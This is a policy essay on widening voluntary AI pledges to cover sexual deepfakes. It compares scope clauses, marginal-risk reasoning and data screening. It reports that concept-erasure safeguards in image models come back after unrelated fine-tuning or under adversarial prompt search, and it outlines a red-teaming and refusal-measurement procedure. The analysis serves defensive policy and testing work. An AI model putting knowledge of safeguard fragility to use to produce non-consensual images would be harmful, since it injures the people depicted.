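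Hobbyists are even further from being covered. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took as much compute to train as Stable Diffusion v1, a third would be 50,000 A100 hours, or more than five years on a single chip. People make variants on ordinary consumer computers, so practically none of them would reach that threshold.

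### The case for and against compute thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter for general-purpose models. Capability tends to rise with compute, developers can estimate compute before training starts, and measuring it costs far less than testing a finished model. They think a threshold should be used to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

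Sara Hooker is more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. Better data and methods let small models outperform much larger ones, and a model can become more capable after training, for example by spending more computation on each answer.

Both arguments have merit for the dangers that frontier pledges address, and the Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. For fake nudes, Hooker's doubts are decisive. The Commission's list of small models includes a language model that took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train but has only 600 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A threshold of 10²³ covers that model but misses Stable Diffusion v1, even though only Stable Diffusion can generate images. Lowering the threshold to 10²²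 would cover Stable Diffusion, but also many harmless text models. Heim and Koessler's argument doesn't help here either, because a filter is useful only if it passes the right models to the next stage.

A small model can also benefit from compute that isn't counted toward its total, as in distillation, where a developer trains it on the outputs of a larger model. The Commission counts the computation used to generate those outputs, unless they are publicly accessible, but not the computation used to train the larger model. The small text model in the example gets much of its ability from a flagship trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but is itself below that threshold.

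Outsiders may find a compute clause hard to check. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated were trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and another 22 that were probably below that threshold but might not be. Many developers had disclosed too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI estimated the compute of some language models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A pledge that relies on compute should therefore include a promise to publish the compute figure.

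### Testing what a model can do

A capability clause covers any model that reaches a stated level in a test, whatever its size or age. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul work roughly this way, with thresholds for severe risks. This suits harms that stay the same as models improve, such as digitally undressing someone in a photograph, because a model with that ability would be covered in 2026 just as it would have been in 2023.

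Which models the clause covers then depends mainly on the choice of test. A test for help with weapons would cover the flagship and perhaps the small model trained on its outputs, but no image generator. A test for sexual images of real people would cover the image generator and the editing feature, and probably the flagship. Drafters would have little existing work to borrow for the second kind of test. Epoch AI found no standard benchmarks for leading image and video models and had to judge them by user preferences and similar evidence, which show how good a picture looks but not whether a model will make sexual images of real people.

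Companies also have to test a model before they know whether the commitment covers it. To keep testing costs down, the commitment could require a short automated check of every model and a full evaluation only of those that fail.

A pledge also needs to determine whether a model is covered by testing it with the safeguards off. Otherwise, a company could argue that its generator is out of scope because a classifier blocks all nudity, then remove the classifier a year later without having to test the model. The Commission takes the equivalent approach to systemic risk, where safeguards count towards managing the risk but don't take the model out of the category.

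### Naming the company or the function

A clause that covers everything a named company offers is the easiest to check, because nobody has to measure a model or rank it against others. The company also can't avoid the commitment by changing the order in which it releases products. Such a clause covers both the old generator and the editing feature. It also suits promises about conduct that don't depend on any one model, such as keeping a team to handle abuse reports.

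The breadth of such a clause is also the main objection to it. Large companies run thousands of models, including spam filters and weather models, and red-teaming all of them for sexual misuse would waste money. A company is likely to insist on vague promises or refuse to sign. Naming a company can also leave out its affiliates. X launched the feature that altered photographs, xAI made the chatbot, and Virginia and Oregon have sued SpaceX. A pledge that named only one of them would invite a dispute over whose product it was.

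A function clause covers any system that can do a particular thing, such as making realistic images of people. It applies regardless of a system's age, size or cost, which makes it the best fit for sexual deepfakes. It also covers harmless products, such as portrait retouching and film effects. Apple raised a similar objection when the Tech Transparency Project counted mainstream photo editors among its 135 apps. The maker of a legitimate photo editor must therefore be able to keep the clause's promises at reasonable cost. A clause about images also does not cover the small text model, which a letting agency could use to score tenants, so each further harm needs its own function specified.

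It is safer to define the models a commitment covers by whether a viewer might believe their images are real than by whether the images are photorealistic. Rombach and Esser describe Stable Diffusion as capable of "photo-realistic images", but among its limitations they write that it "does not achieve perfect photorealism" and may not render faces and people properly. A company could quote those limitations to argue that its generator doesn't make realistic images of people. "Can" is also better than "is designed to", because a maker of general photo software can always deny having designed it for undressing people.

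Drafters can combine the two boundaries, with the company determining who is bound and the function determining which of its products count. Such a clause might read:

> This promise covers every model, product and feature that the company, or any business under common control with it, offers to the public and that can create or alter images a viewer could take for photographs of real people. It applies regardless of the underlying model's age, size or training compute, with or without safeguards.

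In the example, this would cover the flagship, the 2022 generator and the editing feature. It needn't apply to every promise in the pledge. The promise to protect unreleased weights from theft, for instance, could still cover only frontier models, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than what anyone can download.

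## Arguments for and against widening a frontier pledge

A drafter can write a clause that covers every image generator a company offers, but companies have to be willing to sign it. Most published arguments about scope concern frontier AI in general, and few of the people who make them discuss sexual deepfakes, so applying the arguments to NCII takes some inference.

### Reasons to widen

The plainest reason to widen a pledge is that these harms are already happening, whereas frontier pledges deal mostly with possible future ones. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI from the second half of 2026. One, from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, focuses on the race for new capabilities, and two concern independent evaluation. The broadest, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, objects that the race is worsening existing social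 and economic inequities. Its 84 signatories are mostly from the global majority (roughly, countries outside Europe and North America). Pielemeier, whose organisation co-leads the project behind that letter, found that few people had signed more than one of the four. If different people worry about present harms and frontier dangers, a pledge drafted by one group could easily omit the other's concerns.

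The best reply to the case for widening the pledge is that companies already deal with present harms through their ordinary policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes frontier frameworks as an extra layer on top of broader risk policies. Those broader policies failed with Grok. Counts of sexual images generated by the other signatories' products would show whether Grok was an exception.

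A second argument for widening the pledge is that these harms don't require frontier capability. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reports that by early 2024 many prominent image generators could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. But if anyone can run such a model at home, large companies can't stop the harm by controlling their own products. The strength of this objection depends on how many people would run one themselves.

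Signatories also own many of the consumer products involved, including chatbots that edit photographs and the stores that sell nudify apps. They could make promises about these products without a joint pledge, since the White House text of July 2023 expressly allows companies to make further commitments of their own. But a joint pledge eases the pressure from less careful rivals. Companies' records of how many customers they lost after tightening a filter would show how serious that pressure is.

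Finally, a frontier-only pledge may make a company look responsible while its weaker products do harm. Duball reports that when six companies signed the Joint Commitment in September 2026, Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" on model and user safety. One of them was xAI, whose chatbot was still under British investigation. In the companies' defence, the document is short and public, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". Researchers could test the concern by asking people which products they think the pledge covers, or by checking whether companies cite it when journalists ask about deepfakes.

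### Reasons to keep the pledge narrow

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who then led Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, agreed in July that rules should target a small class of frontier models, and none wanted a broad crackdown on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, also focused its proposal for regulation on frontier systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build and come from only five to ten American firms.

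That small number is useful for a pledge. Fist, who doubted in CNAS's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that makers of narrow systems would ever sign, also observed there that the seven signatories of July 2023 included most of the companies able to build at the frontier. A few signatures can therefore cover nearly all frontier development but only a small part of the market for image generators. Coverage may still be better than expected from the number of developers, because many of the smaller ones depend on a few app stores, hosts and advertising networks.

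The Frontier Model Forum bases its case on the nature of the risks. Frontier frameworks, in its view, are most valuable for risks with four features, and NCII has most of them:

- **Heightened marginal risk.** The model must add danger instead of merely replacing an equally effective tool. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models do this for NCII.
- **Severity and scale.** The Forum means catastrophes, with severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. NCII causes severe harm to individuals and affects many people, but it is not a catastrophe in this sense.
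- **Credibility.** There must be a believable path to the harm. For NCII there is no doubt.
- **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm must be sudden or hard to undo. A picture can spread within minutes, and nobody can be sure of deleting every copy.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) fails to meet the criteria for a frontier risk mainly because of its scale. That is a good reason to leave it out of a framework for deciding whether to stop training a model, but not a reason to leave it out of every pledge.

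Companies also study catastrophic risks differently from consumer misuse. For catastrophic risks, they consult weapons experts, run simulated crises and try to forecast abilities that no model yet has. A company can check whether an image editor undresses people by trying it on pictures of invented people, as the Tech Transparency Project did with apps. This difference is a good argument for separate procedures, but it weakens the argument that staff are scarce, because a biologist who tests models for help with pathogens is unlikely to be the person testing a photo editor.

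Companies still have limited money and senior managers' attention. The Forum argues that sorting risks by severity lets companies allocate resources in proportion. Outsiders cannot determine how much money and attention a wider pledge would divert from frontier safety without knowing which work companies cut when they expanded their image-abuse teams.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. For example, if people would make 1,000 fake nudes in a month without a new product and 1,500 once it is available, the product's marginal contribution is 500, even if people use it to make 900 of them.

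Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step test for open foundation models (general-purpose open-weight models). When they applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. Their own analysis of NCII runs as follows:

1. **The threat.** Individuals or groups alter pictures of people they know, or of public figures, without consent.
2. **The risk without open models.** People had long made such pictures with Photoshop, and later with face-swapping tools. One bot on the messaging service Telegram produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
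3. **Existing defences.** Social networks can remove the pictures, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.
4. **The added risk.** Fine-tuned variants can depict a particular person, people without expertise can use them far more easily than Photoshop, and their safeguards are easy to get round.
5. **New defences.** Stopping the spread of general image models isn't feasible, because they need so little computing power. Cracking down on variants made specifically for NCII is.
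6. **Uncertainty.** Models already released will remain open to misuse even if later ones have strong safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" for NCII, but judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time. Marginal risk is therefore a reason to act on NCII, although people often use it to argue against restrictions.

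Their result concerns open models, however, and they compared these mostly with older tools. A company deciding whether to add safeguards to its photo editor now also has to consider the open models. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, and they warn against assuming that a closed product is safer. The table applies several baselines to a hypothetical new photo editor that undresses people in photos on request.

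| Baseline | Likely added harm |
|---|---|
| Photoshop and other tools from before modern image models | Large, because users no longer need skill |
| The company's own previous editor | Little, if that editor did the same |
| Rival editors on sale today | Little, if the rivals are equally careless |
| Open-weight models available for download | Little in ability, but perhaps much in convenience |

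A company could therefore make the same product look dangerous or harmless by choosing its baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of AI developers' safety policies, found their choice of baseline inconsistent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that if companies measure each model against existing ones, total risk could grow exponentially. For example, if each release adds only 5 per cent to the existing harm, ten releases raise it by 63 per cent.

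The Frontier Model Forum accepts that moving baselines can lead to "risk creep", but it also says that a company with a fixed baseline may fall behind others that proceed with weaker safeguards. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, questions in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* whether companies can safely relax their safeguards when their rivals do. It points out that some harms, such as bad health advice from a chatbot, probably increase with the number of users. The same is probably true of fake nudes, because each popular app with an undressing feature gives more people the chance to make one on impulse.

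Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths. NCII is already common, so even a small percentage increase affects many people.

Marginal risk is especially misleading when each company calculates it alone. Suppose that only three services undress people in photographs, and that users refused by one try another. Each company could truthfully say that adding safeguards on its own would not stop these users, even though safeguards at all three would. *marginal risk is bs*, a post about frontier developers on the forum LessWrong, objects more generally that the concept has become a way to justify unacceptable risks. For a joint pledge, the relevant comparison is between all the signatories adding safeguards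 and none of them doing so.

### Whether users would move elsewhere

Opponents of a wider pledge can argue that even joint safeguards achieve little, because blocked users will turn to open models. Users will do so only if they know about the alternatives and think them worth the effort. The alternatives do exist, and the millions of downloads of celebrity variants and the quick return of nudify apps to app stores suggest that some users and sellers are persistent.

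The Grok episode suggests that many people will misuse an image tool built into an app they already use but would not seek one out. By December 2025, open image models had been available to download for more than three years, and nudify websites were easy to find. Yet when X offered its users photo editing, Grok posted roughly 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, it took half a day to reach the 100,000 images that Kapoor and colleagues give as a minimum for the Telegram bot. The comparison is rough, because Grok's total includes images of women in bikinis and X has a huge audience. Still, it is hard to believe that most of these users would otherwise have installed a model at home.

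The figures don't prove it, because nobody knows how many of the users were already making such pictures elsewhere. But even if they all were, the feature on X posted the altered picture publicly, where the woman and her followers could see it, and a private tool doesn't do that. A user who moves to a private tool may make the same image but do less damage with it.

Moving could also make the harm worse, since an open model without filters can produce full nudity where a chatbot might have stopped at underwear. Both effects matter, and a simple calculation can combine them. If *d* is the share of blocked images that users make elsewhere, and *k* is the average harm of each such image compared with one made on the original product, then:

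share of harm prevented = 1 − *d* × *k*

If 40 per cent of the images move elsewhere and each does one and a half times the harm, the safeguard still prevents 40 per cent of the original harm. If half of them move and each does twice the harm, it prevents nothing. Safeguards are therefore useless only if nearly all the images move or the displaced ones are much worse.

The counts of Grok's images and of nudify apps measure neither quantity. Researchers could estimate the first by checking whether visits to nudify websites and downloads of sexual variants rose in the weeks after X's restrictions of January 2026, compared with the same weeks in countries where few people use X. A rise about as large as the fall in Grok's output would support the claim of displacement. Reports from victims before and after the restrictions would help them estimate the second.

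Some signatories, such as Stability AI, also supply the open models that users might move to. In the CNAS commentary, Paul Scharre called the clause on releasing model weights "a gaping hole", because others can remove the safeguards once the weights are public. An uncensored version of Meta's language model Llama 2 was online one day after its release. A company that filters its own app but releases the same image model without lasting safeguards is partly responsible for this displacement.

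### Small developers and the private White House framework

Another objection is that wide pledges burden small companies. TNW's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* argues that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers and security teams to handle a demanding certification process for frontier models, but startups and open-source developers do not. Critics therefore fear regulatory capture, in which established companies shape safety rules that protect them from competition. A wider pledge could do more damage because many more small companies make image tools than frontier models.

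A dispute in August 2026 complicates this argument. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models before release, but it didn't publish the text. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, writes that the framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) says the framework covers only models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The two accounts also differ on whether companies hand over a model up to 30 days or at least 30 days before release.

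This scope was about as narrow as possible, yet smaller and open-source laboratories still complained. They feared customers would prefer closed models with the government's approval, and companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. Other observers thought exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) called the framework significantly worse for small technology companies than its predecessor under President Biden.

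Critics from across the political spectrum objected to the secrecy:

- For the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, argued that evaluations exist to build public trust and that secret ones can't do so. He accepted that some details of the tests should stay classified, but saw no reason to hide the definition of a covered model.
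- Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's.
- The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from a left-leaning think tank, described the framework as voluntary in name only.
- In the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of that institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the public can't judge the tests or see who is shaping them.

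The text was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

The burden argument depends on small companies being better off outside a pledge, but these complaints suggest that exclusion can hurt them too, at least when customers see participation as a sign of quality. This is a reason to publish the text of a pledge on sexual images and let any company sign it, with duties that a small company can afford. Data on the cost of testing and filtering a typical small image app would show whether such duties are realistic.

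Open-source developers have a separate worry about restrictions on releasing weights. Huddleston (2026) argued in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, written for Cato, that policies which hold back competitive open-source models would hurt America's AI industry. Amazon, the Linux Foundation and OpenAI signed an open letter warning that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect (quoted by the programmer Willison). Neither argument justifies a company leaving its own hosted photo editor unfiltered, but both matter more if a pledge also limits which image models companies may release.

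### Vague promises, missing signatories and lawful work

Opponents of a wide scope also fear that it will make every promise vaguer. The broad but unspecific promise to protect children in the White House pledges partly supports this, but the frontier promises had gaps too. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the July 2023 text didn't explain how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model. Drafters have to choose separately how many products a promise covers and how precisely it describes the task. For example, a promise to test whether every photo editor can be used to undress people in images is both wide and precise. Comparing how well companies have kept precise and general promises would show which choice matters more.

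The worst actors, such as the operator of a network of disguised nudify apps, are very unlikely to sign. But xAI, which makes Grok, has signed both the Seoul commitments and the Joint Commitment, though it has stayed out of some industry efforts. Lawfare identifies it as the only major frontier laboratory outside the Frontier Model Forum. A wider pledge would therefore have the most effect on large companies' own products, and could affect hidden operators only through the app stores and other services they use.

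The most lasting objection is that safeguards may block lawful adult and artistic work. Filters can detect nudity more easily than they can determine consent, so a company trying not to miss NCII may block all nudity, including life drawing, medical illustration and pictures that adult performers make of themselves. Kapoor and colleagues raise the broader concern that the developer of a closed model alone decides what is acceptable for all its users. They cite a study that used unfiltered models to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech that most closed models would have suppressed.

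A pledge can lead to fewer refusals of lawful requests if it covers only realistic sexual images of real people who have not consented. Paintings and invented characters would be unaffected, but a performer might still have to prove identity and consent, and some would reasonably refuse to give a company that information. A pledge should therefore require companies to publish how often their safeguards refuse lawful requests as well as how often they miss non-consensual intimate images (NCII). A company that published only the second figure could improve it by blocking everything.

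### Separate pledges, tiers and short wide promises

Drafters can write a separate pledge for each harm, as a group of companies did for sexual images in 2024, instead of choosing between a frontier-only pledge and one that applies every promise to every product. LawAI, a legal research institute, supports the reasoning behind this in its comments on a draft California report about frontier models. It argues that different risks merit different policies with different criteria for inclusion, because a policy on discrimination, for example, concerns different systems and companies than one on cyberattacks. A pledge on non-consensual intimate images could include app stores and image hosts that have no role in frontier safety. The drawback is that companies can sign the easy pledges and skip the others, and a harm without an organised group of campaigners may never get a pledge.

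Another option is a single pledge whose duties vary with what a product can do and how people use it. The White House text of September 2023 already states that risk management should be specific to each system's capabilities. Under such a pledge, a company might thoroughly test whether a photo editor can be used to undress people in images, give a generator that accepts only text a shorter check, and exempt a spam filter. This option spares staff and small developers the most work, but companies would probably classify their own products and have an incentive to place them in a low tier.

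Expected harm could help set the tiers. For catastrophic misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes estimating the harm that would occur without AI, the additional harm that AI enables, and the effect of how a company releases the model. Harm from NCII would be easier to estimate than harm from biological attacks, because NCII is frequent enough to count. A company could multiply the number of attempts by the share that succeed and by an agreed measure of severity, then subtract the harm that would have happened anyway. The main difficulty would be agreeing on how severe the harm from a fake nude is.

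The simplest option is a wide pledge with very few promises. It might cover every image product a signatory offers and require only that the company test for sexual images of real people, fix what it finds and publish the results. These promises are precise enough for outsiders to check, and many small firms could afford to keep them. The pledge would not help against weapons or hacking, so the frontier promises would have to remain alongside it.

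For NCII, the best choice is probably a short, separate pledge that covers products based on what they can do. This would let specialists in catastrophic risk continue their own work. Companies could still sign the frontier pledge and ignore this one, but publishing the signatories of each would at least make the omission visible.

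## Building image and video models that resist sexual misuse

A short pledge on sexual images needs promises about how companies build their models, and drafters can start from three that already exist. In September 2024 the White House announced voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse, a term that covers both NCII and CSAM. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to:

- source their training data responsibly and safeguard it from image-based sexual abuse;
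- use feedback loops and repeated stress-testing during development, so that models don't produce such images;
- remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes free copies of much of the public web, made only the first promise. None of the three promises sets a minimum model capability, so they apply to small image generators as well as flagship models. They also don't specify how to screen the data, how many tests to run or what result would be good enough.

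Five months earlier, Thorn (2024), an American non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, had launched the Safety by Design principles with All Tech Is Human, a group that promotes responsible technology. The principles cover the development, deployment and maintenance of generative AI. According to Thorn's *Generative AI Principles*, an accompanying paper gives measures for applying them to developers, data hosts, social platforms and search engines. The signatories agreed to publish their progress. By March 2025, Thorn (2025) named eleven signatories, two more than at the launch.

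| Signatories | White House promises, September 2024 | Safety by Design |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | All three | Yes |
| Adobe, Cohere | All three | Not listed |
| Common Crawl | Data sourcing only | Not listed |
| Amazon, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Mistral AI, Stability AI | None | Yes |

Google, Meta and Stability AI, which all make image generators, signed Safety by Design but made none of the White House promises. The Safety by Design principles concern sexual harm to children, so they don't oblige the companies to protect adults. Anthropic and Cohere made all three White House promises, but they mainly sold language models at the time, so removing nude pictures required little of them. xAI joined neither set of commitments. Meta (2024) committed to the Safety by Design principles "to be applied as appropriate", which leaves a company about as much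 discretion as the White House's "when appropriate".

### Screening the training data

The need for the first promise became clear in December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 links to suspected CSAM in LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion web links to captioned pictures. He had child-protection specialists confirm many of them. LAION, a German non-profit, had compiled the dataset from Common Crawl's copies of the web, and the developers of Stable Diffusion had trained early versions on parts of it. Thiel discusses the legal and technical problems in a Stanford Law School podcast episode, *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*.

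That is about one link in 1.8 million, so a company that checked a random sample of a few thousand pictures would almost certainly have found nothing. LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version without some 2,200 links to suspected abuse images. Neither step affected copies already downloaded or models already trained.

In the United States, senators proposed a bill on screening training data. In background material, Senator Cornyn, one of its sponsors, says many companies don't screen their data for harmful material because the datasets are so large. According to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, the bill would create a voluntary federal framework and give companies limited protection from liability. That protection matters because a company that searches its data may find it already holds illegal images.

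A company can screen its data in four steps.

The company records which websites and datasets its training images come from, and doesn't use any known for leaked or abusive images. Without this record, it can't trace a bad image or find others from the same source.

**Matching known images.** Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of images they have confirmed as CSAM. The company computes a hash for every picture and compares it with these lists. Some kinds of hash still match after a picture is resized or lightly edited. The company removes each match and reports it where the law requires. Nobody at the company has to look at the pictures, but the method can find only images that a specialist has already seen.

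The same technique can work for adults. StopNCII lets victims create hashes of their own intimate images. The White House reported that Microsoft was using these hashes to find copies of the images in Bing's search results and that Meta had built StopNCII into its reporting systems. A pledge could ask companies to seek permission to check their training data against the hashes.

**Filtering nudity.** A classifier scores each picture for how likely it is to show nudity, and the company discards everything above a chosen score. Even a good classifier makes many mistakes on a large dataset. Suppose that 2 per cent of a billion pictures show nudity, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The company would remove 19 million nude pictures and 9.8 million harmless ones, and a million nude pictures would remain. Lowering the cutoff score would leave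 fewer behind but remove more beach photographs, paintings and medical images.

In 2022, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 so strictly that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew people badly. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1, trained with a looser filter.

**Developers should not train a model on both images of children and adult sexual content.** An image model can combine concepts it learned separately, so a model trained on clothed children and nude adults may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none. Removing known abuse images is therefore not enough. Developers whose models need to show children, as most general image generators do, should remove adult sexual content from the training data, while those building models for lawful adult content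 should remove images of children. Judging age from a picture is unreliable, so it is safer to treat anyone who might be a child as one.

Video needs the same steps, but a filter that checks only one frame can miss abuse elsewhere in the clip. The problem is growing fast. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on CSAM, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet's percentage increase implies that the charity found only 13 in 2024. Both figures count only the videos it found, so people may have made many more.

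The words "when appropriate" in the third promise allow for legitimate exceptions. A company can't train a nudity classifier without pictures of nudity, and training a model for medical illustration requires them too. But the wording also lets a company keep nude pictures for any purpose without telling anyone. A better promise would be to remove them by default and publish a reason for each exception.

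### How much removing data can achieve

A recent case from cybersecurity suggests how much removing training data can reduce a model's abilities. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model whose weights it planned to publish. To limit misuse, it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts.

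The removal therefore doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks. But the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, solving 81 per cent of tasks compared with 33.3 per cent. The new model's other improvements raised its score by several times as much as the removal lowered it.

Removing nude pictures from the training data may work better than this. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas an image model has fewer other ways to learn what a naked body looks like. But it still learns something from paintings, sculptures, swimwear and pictures that the filter missed, and whoever fine-tunes the model later can train it on what is missing. The comparison doesn't show how large the effect would be for images.

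Moonshot's method is more useful to drafters than its result. The company trained one version with the cuts and one without, so it could measure what the cuts achieved. A developer of image models could do this cheaply with two small models before training the large one, then publish how often each produces nudity and how well each draws clothed people. Without this comparison, a company can report that it removed ten million pictures, but nobody will know whether the removal made a difference.

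### Suppressing a concept in a finished model

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to suppress a concept in an existing model. They call this concept erasure, although the methods don't reliably erase the concept.

Most of this research concerns diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. At each step the model predicts which part of the current image is noise, and the user's text influences the prediction. To suppress nudity, a developer compares two predictions for the same noisy image, one made with a text that mentions nudity and one with no text at all. The difference between them is the direction in which the word "nude" pushes the picture. The developer then trains the model to go the opposite way:

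new target = *P*(no text) − *λ* × [*P*(nudity) − *P*(no text)]

Here *P* is the original model's prediction, and *λ* sets how strongly the developer pushes the model away from nudity. If *λ* were zero, the model would respond to a request for nudity as if the user had typed nothing. Other methods change the parts of the model that connect words with areas of the picture, or calculate new parameters directly.

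These methods can work well as long as the model isn't modified. But *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a set of tests for suppressed models, concludes that current methods mainly break the link between words and pictures without fully removing the concept. *VisualErase* (2026) likewise reports that a model may still produce the images after it stops responding to the words. A developer who tests only with written requests can therefore overestimate how much these methods have removed.

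Suppressed concepts can also return when a model is fine-tuned for an unrelated purpose. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) suppressed several concepts in early versions of Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the models on four photographs to draw a particular dog. Their most detailed results concern guns. The table gives the share of tests in which the suppressed concept appeared, before and after one common type of fine-tuning. In the harder test, the researchers searched for prompts that would bring the concept back.

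| Method | Basic test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, an established method | 2% → 24% | 20% → 51% |
| Co-Erasing, which also learns from images | 0% → 14% | 10% → 48% |
| The new method without its protective step | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% |
| The new method, SHACE | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |

The protective step is based on the finding that fine-tuning changes some parts of a model much less than others. If a developer stores the suppression in the stable parts, later training tends to restore their original behaviour. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable parts alone and makes its changes elsewhere. The version without this step did best in the harder test before fine-tuning but worst in the basic test afterwards, so testing at release can favour the less durable method.

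Most of the scores are multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests about 50 prompts per test. Small differences between methods therefore mean little, but the rise from 2 to 24 per cent is too large to dismiss. The results for guns may not carry over exactly to nudity, but Li and colleagues also generated 4,703 images from a standard set of inappropriate prompts. Four older methods left some exposed body parts in them, whereas SHACE left few. All the models in the study date from 2022, and newer ones may behave differently.

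The effect on picture quality is harder to establish. Researchers often use a measure called FID, which compares generated pictures with real photographs and is lower when they are more alike. Before fine-tuning, the seven methods that Li and colleagues compared scored between 32 and 36 in the gun tests, and the protective step raised SHACE's score by less than one point. One method's score rose from 36 to 57 after a different type of fine-tuning, a serious loss of quality. But the comparison doesn't include the original model's score, so we can't tell how much the suppression itself reduced quality.

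FID also averages over pictures of all kinds of subjects, so a model could score well while drawing people in swimwear badly. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, criticises existing tests for rarely checking whether a model can still draw things that resemble the suppressed concept. For nudity, these include swimwear, breastfeeding, surgery and classical sculpture, and a company should test them separately.

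Li and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method of this kind, including their own, can generally guarantee that a model won't relearn a concept when someone trains it on that concept. Suppression is therefore a weak safeguard for open-weight models. It is more useful for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because customers can't retrain it without the company's permission. But the company may fine-tune the model every few months to improve it, which could accidentally undo the suppression. A company that relies on suppression should repeat its tests after every update.

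### Measuring how often a model refuses

The second White House promise, on stress-testing, is the easiest to turn into a number, at least for images of adults. Testers can use pictures of invented adults, or of real ones who have agreed in writing to take part. A full test might go as follows:

1. Write a large set of forbidden requests. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, an industry guide, recommends imitating how people really misuse systems, including in several languages, within the limits of the law.
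2. Run the requests on the product as customers will use it, including any filters on live requests and outputs, and then on the model alone.
3. Count how often a sexual image results. A classifier can sort the pictures, with people checking a sample.
4. Run a second set of lawful requests, such as swimwear adverts and anatomy drawings, and count how many the product refuses.
5. Fix the failures, add them to the set along with any that users report later, and run everything again. This is the "feedback loop" in the promise.

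The more requests a company tests, the more it can conclude from a good result. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. A company that finds no failures in 100 tests can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below 3 per cent. If it finds none in 3,000 tests, it can claim a rate below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence. If one test fails, it needs about 4,750 tests in total to make that claim.

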